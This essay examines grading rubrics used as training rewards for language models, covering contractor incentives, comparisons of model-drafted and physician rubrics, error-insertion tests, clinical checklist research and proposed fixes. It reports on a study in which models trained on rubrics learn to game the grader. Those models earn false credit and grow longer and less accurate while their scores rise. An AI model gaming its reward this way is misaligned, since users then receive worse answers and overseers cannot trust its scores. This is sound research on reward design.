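No published study seems to compare rubrics written for hourly pay with those written for a fixed fee, but the incentives are fairly easy to work out. If a vendor pays $150 for each accepted rubric, an author who finishes in an hour earns $150 an hour. An author who spends another half hour imagining how a calm, accurate answer could still harm the child earns $100 an hour. Hourly pay removes that penalty, but the vendor then pays for slow work and has a reason to impose time limits and monitoring.

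Reviewers' incentives can make them too lenient or too strict. Approving a rubric may take a few minutes, while rejecting one means writing an explanation and perhaps arguing with the author, so a reviewer paid per review earns the most by approving everything. Reviewers rewarded for finding faults will find some in every rubric, mostly small wording problems that are easy to prove. The vendor also has a reason to prefer lenient reviewers, because strict ones delay work the developer is waiting for.

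Contractors learn from reviews which criteria get accepted. A criterion such as "lists at least three warning signs" passes every time, while reviewers send back "gives advice in proportion to the risk" and ask how to measure it. After a few rejections, a contractor who needs the income will probably stop submitting the second kind. The acceptance rate goes up, but the rubrics contain less of the clinical judgment the developer hired a physician to supply.

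A vendor could check its reviewers by giving them some rubrics with planted faults and some that several experts have already found sound. Reviewers who approve the faulty ones are too lenient, and those who reject the sound ones are too strict. If pay depends on only one of these error rates, reviewers will make more of the other error.

### Contractors who use AI

Some contractors let a chatbot do the work. A Mercor spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal, in an article that Mint republished, that the company had caught some people using AI to critique AI. She didn't say how many, and Mercor probably doesn't know the true number. Shrinking deadlines are one likely motive, as they were for the retail expert described earlier.

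The developer then gets a chatbot's judgment instead of the physician's judgment it paid for, and the chatbot may be the same model the developer is trying to improve. If that model tends not to ask whether the child is drinking fluids, a rubric it writes may well leave out that question too. A reviewer might not notice the omission because the other criteria read well.

Monitoring software like Mercor's can catch someone who opens a chatbot on the work computer, but not someone who uses one on a phone. A vendor could also run the text through a program that looks for signs of machine writing. Rubrics are hard for such programs to judge, because project rules require short, uniform, self-contained statements, and chatbots tend to write that way anyway.

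Even an accurate detector flags many innocent people when cheating is uncommon. Suppose 50 of 1,000 contractors use AI, and the detector catches 80% of them but also flags 3% of the honest ones. It would flag 40 AI users and about 29 honest contractors, so roughly 42% of the people flagged would be innocent. No vendor appears to have published its real error rates.

A false accusation can be expensive for the contractor. One person, mentioned earlier, reported going unpaid for $3,000 of work over alleged cheating, which they denied. The vendor can also lose experts, and those with other income are the most likely to leave. Those who stay may start avoiding the tidy phrasing that the project's rules require.

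A short conversation with the expert is probably fairer than a detector for AI-written text. A physician who set a penalty at -8 should be able to explain why it isn't -4 and what kind of answer would change their mind. Someone who pasted in a chatbot's rubric would find this difficult unless they had thought about the rubric and agreed with it, and in that case the developer has lost much less.

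### Model rubrics in the first comparison

Writing rubrics by hand is slow and expensive, so developers and researchers openly have language models write them, though contractors get dismissed for doing the same. In 2025, Gunjal and colleagues made an early comparison of handwritten and model-written rubrics. They trained several versions of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on HealthBench conversations, each with a different source of reward, and scored them on held-out conversations using physicians' criteria.

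| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Grader model's overall rating, with no rubric | 23.9% |
| Grader model's comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-drafted rubrics, made without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubrics | 34.8% |
| Model-drafted rubrics, made with reference answers | 35.9% |

The model-drafted rubrics made with reference answers did 1.1 points better than the physicians' own, even though physicians had written the test criteria. But a difference that small could easily be chance. In another experiment in the same paper, a setup that appears almost identical scored 37.2% instead of 35.9%. The safer conclusion is that the two kinds of rubric worked about equally well.

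The reference answers were another source of expert judgment, and Gunjal and colleagues describe them as a stand-in for expert supervision. Without them, the score fell by 3.9 points, and the rubrics were barely more useful than comparing each response with a reference answer. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that an expert can write an answer instead of a list of criteria than that a developer can do without the expert.

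The design may also have hidden some of what the physicians contributed. The grader model read the whole rubric and gave a single rating from 1 to 10, so the exact weights probably mattered less than they do when software adds up points. The models were also weak by current standards, yet rubrics that GPT-4o wrote without reference answers led to a score of 34.2%, close to the 34.8% from the physicians' rubrics.

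### What later work found

Model-drafted rubrics have since become much more useful for training. *RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used several models to write rubrics for about 110,000 requests, merged the models' lists, and added harder criteria that separate an excellent answer from an exceptional one. A 14-billion-parameter model trained with these rubrics scored 69.3 on HealthBench, compared with the 67.2 OpenAI had reported for GPT-5. When Li and colleagues rewrote the rubrics for the questions in Gunjal and colleagues' medical training set, the resulting HealthBench score rose from 47.7 to 62.1.

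The study didn't include a model trained on physicians' rubrics for comparison, so it can't show whether experts would have done better. Part of the final score also came from an earlier stage in which the model imitated GPT-5.1's best answers. With rubric rewards alone, the model scored 66.2.

The method also dropped criteria that subtract points. Including them lowered the HealthBench score from 66.2 to 63.2, which Li and colleagues attribute to the grader model's mistakes on such criteria. In the fever example, dropping the penalty for a needless emergency visit would make training favor Answer C, which recommends one, so a change made to work around the grader's mistakes would settle the question on which the physicians disagreed.

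Other projects have a model learn from human judgments. *OpenRubrics* (2025) trained a small model to write rubrics, using pairs of answers in which one was better. Meta trained its rubric-writing model on experts' rubrics, which raised its F1 score for matching the criteria in unseen expert rubrics from 0.639 to 0.790. The higher score would result, for example, if the model missed about a fifth of the experts' criteria and about a fifth of its own matched none of theirs. Meta's work was on instruction following, where the request itself states most of the criteria, so a rubric for a question about a feverish child would probably be harder to reproduce.

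RubricBench gives much less encouraging results. Zhang and colleagues asked models to choose the better of two answers, using either a rubric the model had written or one written by people. GPT-5.1 was right 54.6% of the time with its own rubrics and 82.9% with the human ones. Across seven models, the human rubrics raised accuracy by 22 to 28 percentage points. The model-drafted rubrics included only 26% to 54% of the human criteria, depending on the method, and more than half of their criteria matched none of the human ones.

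In one case, a user asks what the savings will be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The human-written rubric rewards an answer that asks for the rate. The model-written rubric rewards correct arithmetic, so an answer that assumes 3% and calculates the savings scores higher. If a model drafted the fever rubric in the same way, the rubric might reward a confident answer over one that asks whether the child is drinking.

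The gap was widest on safety. Using its own rubrics, Gemini 3 Flash chose the better answer in 25% of safety cases with one method, below the 50% expected from guessing. With human rubrics, it chose the better answer 91% of the time.

These figures overstate how weak model-drafted rubrics are in ordinary use, because Zhang and colleagues chose pairs in which the worse answer looked better. Training on such rubrics can work partly because, over thousands of ordinary tasks, a rubric only has to score the better answer higher more often than not. But when the model should ask a question, refuse or admit a limit, the rubric may consistently score the worse answer higher.

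*RubricRAG* (2026) found that rubrics that models wrote without seeing examples captured some of the general intent of human rubrics but not their detailed clinical criteria. Showing the model human rubrics for similar requests helped.

Tkachenko and colleagues used model-drafted and expert rubrics to rank answers from eight models, some newer than the one that wrote the rubrics. The average correlation between the rankings was 0.428, which roughly means that about 65% of pairs were in the same order under both rubrics. Rubrics from OpenRubrics averaged only about 0.17, but they came from a much smaller model that saw only the request.

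The 65% figure is less poor than it sounds, because experts also differ from one another. In the study of AI-written medical notes discussed earlier, two clinicians' rubrics agreed on roughly 70% to 80% of pairs. The comparison is loose, since the tasks were different and those clinicians could start from the same draft, but it suggests that a good part of the gap between models and experts is ordinary disagreement between experts.

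Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review model-drafted rubrics, and say this still saves an enormous amount of time. Handshake AI sells expert labor, so it has an interest in that advice, but the results on safety and missing information support it.

### Whose judgment an edited draft records

An expert who writes a rubric from scratch has to decide what matters. When a model drafts it first, the expert might start with 27 well-written criteria, about the average number in *Rubricon* after one round of refinement, and mostly has to decide whether anything is wrong with them. The model has already chosen the topics, their order and their relative importance, and a missing criterion is the easiest problem to overlook.

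Descriptions of a dataset can obscure this difference. Liu and colleagues say that physicians both wrote and independently reviewed PhysicianBench's tasks. Specialists wrote the original consultation replies, but a model helped turn them into tasks and checkpoints, and the paper's appendix describes the eleven physicians as second-tier reviewers. The finished checkpoints are a model's selections from a specialist's opinion, approved by an internist.

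The number of edits is a poor measure of what the expert added. Suppose a model drafts the fever rubric with a penalty of -4 for a needless emergency visit, and training on that draft would favor Answer C. If one physician reworded four criteria without changing their meaning, training would still favor Answer C. Another physician who changed only the penalty, to -8, would make training favor Answer D.

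A vendor could therefore save every draft and score the same set of answers with both the draft and the edited rubric. If the ranking of the answers almost never changes, the edits have had little effect on training, however many there were. The draft may already have been good, or the expert may have been tired and clicked "approve".

The vendor can separate the two explanations by planting faults. It could remove the criterion about warning signs from some drafts, or put a dangerous dose in others, and count how many experts notice. An expert who catches most of the faults and leaves the other drafts unchanged has probably read those drafts and agreed with them. An expert who misses most of the faults has contributed little beyond their credentials.

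Neither test shows what the expert would have written without the draft. To find out, a vendor would have to ask some experts to write rubrics from scratch for a random sample of tasks, then check whether the edited rubrics rank answers more like those rubrics or more like the model's drafts. If the edited rubrics stay close to the drafts, the developer is mostly training on the model's judgment. A few hundred tasks would probably be enough, and the vendor could also use the rubrics written from scratch to train its next rubric-writing model.

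## Testing whether a rubric captures the professional standard

A rubric can pass all of these checks and still give high scores to poor work. To find out whether it does, someone has to compare its scores with a standard that doesn't come from the rubric.

### What professions expect of competent work

A professional standard is the level of work that a profession, its regulator or a court expects of a competent member. Official statements of these standards are short and general. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, lawyers must bring the knowledge, skill, thoroughness and preparation that a client's matter reasonably requires. In England, a doctor's treatment generally isn't negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would accept it and that opinion is logically defensible. American courts broadly ask what a reasonably competent physician would have done in the same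 situation, and usually rely on expert witnesses for the answer.

Professionals apply these standards to finished work, knowing the circumstances, but a rubric's author has to decide what matters before any answer exists. A rubric also tends to describe the one treatment its author prefers, although the English rule accepts any of several respectable ones. And an answer that already meets the standard can still earn more points under a rubric by adding material, whereas a court decides only whether the work was good enough.

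Competence also involves putting details together. *A review of instruments for assessing complex vocational competence* (2017) notes that models of professional skill often include the ability to assess a problem as a whole. Suppose a parent writes that a two-year-old has a mild fever, drank a little at lunch and is quieter than usual. None of these details is alarming alone, but an experienced pediatrician might worry about the combination. A model could earn points for a sensible comment on each detail and still tell the parent not to worry. The legal rubric for the wiretapping case had a similar gap, because it did not account for which argument came first.

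### Tacit knowledge and simple omissions

Critics of rubrics claim that some professional judgment is tacit, so even the expert who has it can't put it into words. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang and colleagues suggest that analytical depth, persuasive force and strategic judgment in legal work may be partly tacit, and GDPval left out tasks that depend heavily on tacit knowledge. If the critics are right, a longer rubric won't capture this kind of judgment.

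The other claim is only that a particular rubric omits a criterion its author could have written. This is much easier to prove, and the author can fix the rubric by adding the criterion.

Asking experts about a specific answer can help to distinguish an omission in the rubric from tacit knowledge that experts can't put into words. Suppose a pediatrician dislikes an answer that earned full marks. If the pediatrician objects because a parent following the answer would repeat the medicine too often, the rubric has an omission. If several pediatricians separately reject the answer and none can explain why, tacit knowledge becomes a more plausible explanation. If only one rejects it, the objection may be a matter of taste.

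Many real cases probably fall in between. A physician can put every part of their judgment into words, explaining each mistake on seeing it. But the rubric will always be incomplete, because the physician couldn't have listed in advance every mistake a model might make.

### Inserting a known error

The most direct test is to put a serious mistake into an answer and see whether its score falls. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with three medical benchmarks in *When Rubrics Fail*. They chose 13 types of error that earlier research on medical AI had documented, and revised the list after clinicians commented on it. The examples below apply these error types to the question about the feverish child.

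| Type of error | What it might look like |
|---|---|
| Fabricated evidence | Cites a study that doesn't exist |
| Failure to seek information | Reassures the parent without asking about warning signs |
| Wrong diagnosis | Blames teething when the symptoms suggest an ear infection |
| Missed contraindication | Recommends aspirin, which is unsafe for a child with a viral infection |
| Overconfidence | States that the illness is definitely a virus |
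| Omission | Leaves out when to seek urgent care |
| Overgeneralization | Applies a finding about teenagers to a toddler |
| Unnecessary urgent care | Sends a child with a mild cold to the emergency department |
| Additional diagnosis | Adds possible asthma without any evidence |
| Threshold error | Gives the wrong temperature for calling a doctor |
| Dosage error | Gives the wrong amount of medicine or the wrong interval between doses |
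| Failure to urge needed care | Advises waiting when the child is limp and hard to wake |
| Treatment error | Recommends antibiotics for a virus |

OpenAI's o3 wrote the original answers, including answers to 500 HealthBench questions. Two models identified which errors could fit each answer. A dosage error, for example, only fits an answer that mentions medicine. Another model inserted one error and left the rest unchanged. A program checked the edit, and another model checked that the error was present and could plausibly affect the patient's care. A grader model then scored the original and edited answers against the benchmark's own rubric.

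Twelve clinical reviewers (five doctors, four medical students, two physiotherapists and a pharmacist) examined 117 of the HealthBench pairs, with two reviewers for each pair. In 80.3% of their reviews, they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. The two reviewers agreed on 69.2% of the pairs. Most of their disagreement concerned fabricated evidence, overconfidence, additional diagnoses and unnecessary urgent care. Without those four types of error, agreement rose to 84%. Most reviewers thought unnecessary urgent care was unlikely to harm the patient, so they would probably have set a milder penalty for it than the -8 in the fever rubric.

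On all three benchmarks, the most common result was a tie: the answer with the error got the same score as the original. Farrow and colleagues summarized the results with a number that counts each tie as half a win:

$$\text{discrimination} = \text{share of pairs where the original scores higher} + \tfrac{1}{2} \times \text{share of ties}$$

Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect rubric gives 1. HealthBench reached only 0.599. A rubric would score about the same if, for example, it rated the original higher in 30% of pairs, equal in 60% and lower in 10%. HealthBench Professional was close to 0.5, probably in part because its rubrics have about two criteria per question, compared with more than eleven in HealthBench.

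Results varied widely by type of error. On HealthBench, the original answer scored higher in most pairs for only three of the 13 types, and for six types the result was no better than chance. The reviewers all agreed that dosage and threshold errors could change a patient's care, but the rubrics were especially poor at detecting them. In one published example, a hundredfold overdose made no visible difference to the score.

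The likely reason is that physicians can foresee some mistakes better than others. A physician can expect a model to underestimate an emergency and write a criterion about it, but can't easily guess which number in an answer will be wrong. The fever rubric gives 5 points for the right dose for the child's weight. An answer could earn all 5 points and still tell the parent to repeat the dose every two hours, which would lead to an overdose.

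The study's inserted errors may differ from those that models make on their own, and nobody verified that the original answers were free of mistakes. A tie is sometimes reasonable, since reviewers thought that about a fifth of the errors wouldn't change the patient's care. But the grader model doesn't seem to be the main cause of the ties, which were still the most common result when two other models graded 2,039 of the HealthBench pairs.

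A related test removes good content instead of adding bad content. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and had a language model delete everything the criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit to 82.0% of those it had credited before the deletion, and GPT-5.4-mini to 69.8%. In one case, the rubric required the model to ask where a patient lived. The answer said only that guidelines differ between regions, and the grader still gave it credit. The rubric writer had thought of the right criterion, but it would have had little effect in training.

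### Asking judges who haven't seen the rubric

Training tests a rubric more harshly than a fixed set of answers does, because the model gets many thousands of attempts to find easy points. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained the small model Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers in some training runs, and the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B did so in others. Three stronger models from different companies then judged the results.

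With the weaker grader, much of the apparent progress was false. Early in medical training, the three judges unanimously rejected 39% of the model's newly earned credit, by weight, and by the end they rejected 65%. With the better grader, this share stayed between 15% and 21%. Across all the runs, 36% of the wrongly credited criteria contained several requirements and the answer met only some of them, which is another argument against bundling requirements into one criterion.

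But a better grader couldn't make up for what the rubrics left out. After medical training with GPT-OSS-120B, the judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics. Without the rubrics, the same judges preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%, so the two verdicts must have conflicted on at least 64% of prompts.

The judges also rated the answers on five qualities, using a scale from 1 to 7:

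| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | -0.85 |
| Overall quality | -1.02 |
| Relevance | -1.10 |
| Conciseness | -2.91 |

To look for an explanation in the rubrics, Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 12,956 criteria. Of the total weight, 90.2% rewarded answers for including something, and only 8.6% depended on whether a statement was true or whether the answer avoided a fault. During training, the model being trained met more of the inclusion criteria (up from 27.6% to 42.5%) but slightly fewer of the others (down from 51.6% to 49.6%). Its answers became longer and made more factual claims, including more false ones. There are far too many ways to mislead a reader for a rubric's author to list them all, while the facts an answer should contain are fairly easy to list.

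The rubrics came from RubricHub, so language models wrote them rather than expert contractors. RubricHub's lack of penalties probably made the imbalance worse. In HealthBench's rubrics, which physicians wrote, inclusion criteria had 76.1% of the weight and the others 22.5%. A model trained on physicians' rubrics might therefore lose less accuracy and concision, but most of its reward would still come from meeting inclusion criteria.

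Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation they found doesn't prove that the imbalance caused the decline. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a similar reversal but attributes much of it to adding up points. Both explanations could be partly right. Adding up points encourages the model to include more material, and the missing penalties mean it loses no points for doing so.

A more serious weakness is that language models did the judging. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two other models compared answers from the trained and untrained models without a rubric. On medical questions, one judge preferred the untrained model in 65.7% of pairs and the other in 93.6%. On scientific questions, the figures were 1.2% and 90.3%, so that result depended almost entirely on the judge and is less convincing than the medical one. On writing tasks, both judges nearly always preferred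 the trained model, so the decline doesn't affect every kind of work.

Mahmoud and colleagues ran each training setup only once, so the exact percentages could change in a second run. But all three judges agreed on whether each quality had improved or declined. A stronger test would have physicians compare the answers without seeing the rubric or knowing which model wrote them.

### Checklists and overall ratings in clinical exams

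Medical schools have compared checklists with experts' overall judgments for decades. They usually do this in the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), in which candidates move between stations and perform a short task at each, such as interviewing an actor playing a patient. The examiner ticks items on a checklist, rates the performance as a whole, or does both.

In 1996, Regehr and colleagues tested 53 surgery residents with one to six years of training. The residents operated on models at eight stations, and two surgeons marked each station. Both surgeons gave an overall rating, but one filled in a checklist first.

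The results, published in 1998, favored overall ratings. These ratings were more consistent from station to station, with reliabilities of 0.85 and 0.89, compared with 0.79 for the checklist. They also tracked experience better. Checklist scores explained 58% of the variation in residents' level of training, and adding the same surgeon's overall rating raised this to 71%. Filling in a checklist first didn't improve the overall rating.

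Regehr and colleagues also had the finished operations assessed independently, and the overall ratings predicted those assessments better too. This matters because a surgeon who recognizes a senior resident might give a high rating for that reason alone.

In *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise*, Hodges, Regehr and colleagues (1999) found that experienced family doctors interviewing simulated psychiatric patients received better overall ratings than residents and students, but lower checklist scores. This is probably because experienced doctors ask fewer questions and focus on the ones that matter, while students ask everything. The physicians who scored poorly on ClinConsensus's rubrics may have lost points for the same reason. A reward based on such a checklist would train a model to imitate a thorough student rather than an experienced doctor.

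The education researcher D. Royce Sadler described a similar problem with university work in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading* (2009). A marker may consider an essay brilliant even though it isn't outstanding on every criterion, or may notice an important strength or weakness that no criterion mentions. Sadler argued that preset criteria don't capture the whole of a marker's judgment and can distort the grade. A grader model that follows its instructions will return the total even when a university marker could see the mismatch and question the grade.

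Later findings are more favorable to checklists. *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography* tested how well 45 physicians performed heart ultrasounds. A checklist and an overall scale both distinguished levels of expertise, and the checklist was more reliable. The checklist rated each item on a five-point scale instead of yes or no, which may have helped. *Comparison of checklist and anchored global rating instruments for performance rating* found the two methods about equally good in simulated pediatric emergencies, with agreement between raters above 0.9 for both.

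By contrast, one later paper, *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training*, found the checklist to be the least reliable of three methods. Checklist scores correlated at 0.19 with an overall rating of the same performance, compared with 0.85 for a nine-item scale of broader competencies.

Checklist design probably explains much of the difference. Homer, Fuller and colleagues note in *Shining a spotlight on scoring in the OSCE* that checklists have developed from simple yes-or-no items toward groups of items and key features that can be weighted differently. The older criticism applies best to long lists of small, equally weighted items. Most training rubrics have weights, but they still use yes-or-no verdicts and are often long.

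A checklist that measures medical students well could still be a poor reward for training a model. An exam checklist covers only a sample of what a student can do, but a student who remembers to ask about allergies has probably learned many other things that the list doesn't mention, so the score can be a fair guide to general competence. Reinforcement learning weakens the connection between score and competence because it rewards the model for the listed items whether or not the rest of its work improves.

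### What written criteria do well

Specific criteria make it easier for a grader model to catch mistakes. Farrow and colleagues tested three kinds of rubric on 490 pairs of correct and false medical answers before inserting errors into benchmark answers. The most specific rubrics were best at distinguishing correct answers from false ones, and the choice of grader model mattered less with them. When the researchers removed the criteria that checked particular facts, discrimination on the hardest pairs fell from 0.792 to 0.662, and ties rose from 3.6% to 39%. The models that wrote the most specific rubrics had an advantage because they had seen information about the correct answer. An expert who knows the answer would have a similar advantage.

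This result is a reason not to replace specific criteria with a general one such as "the answer is accurate and safe". But the same study shows that specific criteria fail when they concern the wrong facts. The experts therefore need to write specific criteria about the most dangerous mistakes, and the developer needs another way to find mistakes the experts didn't expect.

Written criteria also make scores more consistent. *RubricsTree* (2026) evaluated AI health assistants with many yes-or-no criteria and compared the results with six experts' judgments. Agreement on the overall scores was 0.876, compared with 0.291 for a method that scored answers against broad principles. A language model produced the broad scores, so this doesn't show that criteria are better than an expert's holistic judgment. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), grader models with a rubric differed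 by an average of only 0.021 within a model family and 0.039 between families, though graders can agree this closely even when the rubric is incomplete.

Professionals use checklists too. Before an operation, a surgical team confirms the patient's identity, the site of the operation and any allergies. These lists remind trained people of steps they might forget, and nobody uses them to measure how good the surgeon is. The items also aren't interchangeable, so confirming the patient's allergies doesn't make up for operating on the wrong knee. An ordinary rubric would give partial credit. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* draws this distinction between protocols and tallies, citing the surgeon Atul Gawande's *The Checklist Manifesto*.

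Holistic judgment has faults too. GDPval's experts often disagreed when they compared finished work. *Correlation between task-based checklists and global rating scores*, a study of clinical exams in Saudi Arabia, warns that overall ratings are open to bias. It also says that items chosen by an expert panel often don't capture why a candidate did badly, so neither method is safe to rely on alone.

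In *JudgmentBench*, lawyers compared two pieces of legal work in about 40% of the time they took to score them with a rubric. Their comparisons also came closer to the quality ranking that the researchers had built into the work. This is good evidence for holistic comparison in legal evaluation, provided that ranking was right. Yang and colleagues caution that a comparison doesn't explain why one piece is better, and that its value for training remains an open question.

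Using such comparisons as the reward would be too expensive. The modest training run described earlier produced 19,200 groups of eight answers. If an expert took an hour to rank each group, at Mercor's average rate of $111 an hour, the rankings would cost about $2.1 million. Developers therefore need a way to correct a grader model's scores with a small number of expert judgments.

### Fact checks and broader criteria

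Checking an answer's claims against outside sources can catch unexpected mistakes. Farrow and colleagues tried this on 380 HealthBench pairs in which the rubric had given both versions the same score. Software split each answer into claims, searched for evidence and flagged any claim that the evidence didn't support. It found about 78% of the inserted errors, and did especially well on wrong doses, fabricated evidence and unsupported diagnoses.

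But the software also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers. Nobody had verified the originals, so some of those claims may have been wrong, but a developer that subtracted points for every flag would probably penalize many correct statements. A model could then learn to write too vaguely to be checked. Fact checks also can't detect a missing warning. For now, they are better suited to choosing which answers a physician should read than to setting the reward directly.

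Another option is to add a criterion for each known type of error. In the same study, these criteria caught 90.6% of fabricated evidence and 86.4% of unnecessary urgent care, but only 61.8% of treatment errors. They also caused false alarms, especially about real studies too recent to be in the grader model's training data. The method helps most when an expert has already seen a model make a mistake and can describe it.

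Broader criteria can cover what a list of facts leaves out. The earlier experiment in which one broad criterion improved training is encouraging, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a similar gain from changing only how the grader used the rubric. When the grader read the full list and gave one overall score, the trained model scored 36.7 on physicians' separate criteria. That was 10.7 points higher than when software added up the points, but still well below the untrained model's score. A broad judgment also depends more on what the grader knows, which is risky in a specialist field.

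### Rubrics that change during training

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a medical model with fixed rubrics. A stronger judge's score for the model peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps and then declined, while the score from the grader used in training kept rising to 72%. The researchers then tried leaving out a random part of each rubric at every step, so that the model couldn't rely on any one criterion.

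Leaving out about half the criteria at each step raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. The science model still lost 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 under ordinary training. The method takes almost no extra computation, but it uses only the criteria the expert has already written, so it can't supply a missing one.

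Fan and Yoon's method revises the rubric after each stage of training. It gives more weight to criteria that the model often misses and rewrites loosely worded ones. For example, "considers the patient's location" could become "asks for the patient's location". The method accepts new wording only if it improves agreement with reference verdicts on separate cases and keeps the original meaning. The grader must also confirm that the answer contains the required content. Together with other changes to the reward, these steps raised scores on a set of difficult HealthBench questions by 2.46 to 3.19 points over the comparison methods.

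Keeping the original meaning protects the expert's intention from a model that might lower the requirements, but it also keeps the expert's omissions. To correct them, someone would have to read the new answers during training and have the authority to add a criterion. After each stage, a physician could read the few dozen answers whose scores had risen most, since those are the most likely to contain a new trick.

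### Expert comparisons and real outcomes

A developer could also check the rubric regularly against experts' holistic judgments. Medical schools do something similar. *Investigating disparity between global grades and checklist scores in OSCEs* (Pell, Homer and Fuller, 2015) used gaps between examiners' overall grades and checklist scores to find exam stations with problems. A large gap can help a school choose which stations to review, but it doesn't show which score is right.

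To test a training rubric, the developer could show experts pairs of answers, one from before training and one from after, without the rubric or any sign of which came first. With 200 comparisons, the margin of error would be about 7 percentage points, which is easily precise enough to detect a reversal like the one Mahmoud and colleagues found. The experts should come from outside the project, because anyone who has worked with the rubric may have started to judge by it. If they prefer the older answers, the developer can stop training and ask them why. Their reasons would show which criteria to add, and cases where they agree on the better answer but can't explain why would be the best available evidence of tacit knowledge.

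Experts could also write or choose complete answers for the model to imitate. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested this with the example answers that RubricHub supplies. The model trained on them scored 66.3 on the physicians' criteria, higher than both the untrained model and the one trained on rubric rewards, but its score on a medical exam fell from 65.2 to 59.5. A model can learn emphasis and proportion from an example without anyone having to describe them, but it may also copy habits the expert wouldn't defend.

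The strongest test would measure what happens to patients and clients, but serious outcomes are often rare. Suppose 0.3% of feverish children have a dangerous infection, and better advice would cut the share of these infections that families miss from 20% to 10%. That would reduce missed infections from 6 to 3 per 10,000 children. A study would need about 78,000 families in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

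A developer with enough users could reach that number, but it would also have to learn what happened to each child and whether the parents followed the advice. Legal outcomes are even harder to interpret, because a client can lose despite a good memo and nobody may ever challenge a bad one. Common outcomes that arrive quickly are more practical to use, such as whether the parent understood the advice, called again the next day, or went to the emergency department and was sent home.
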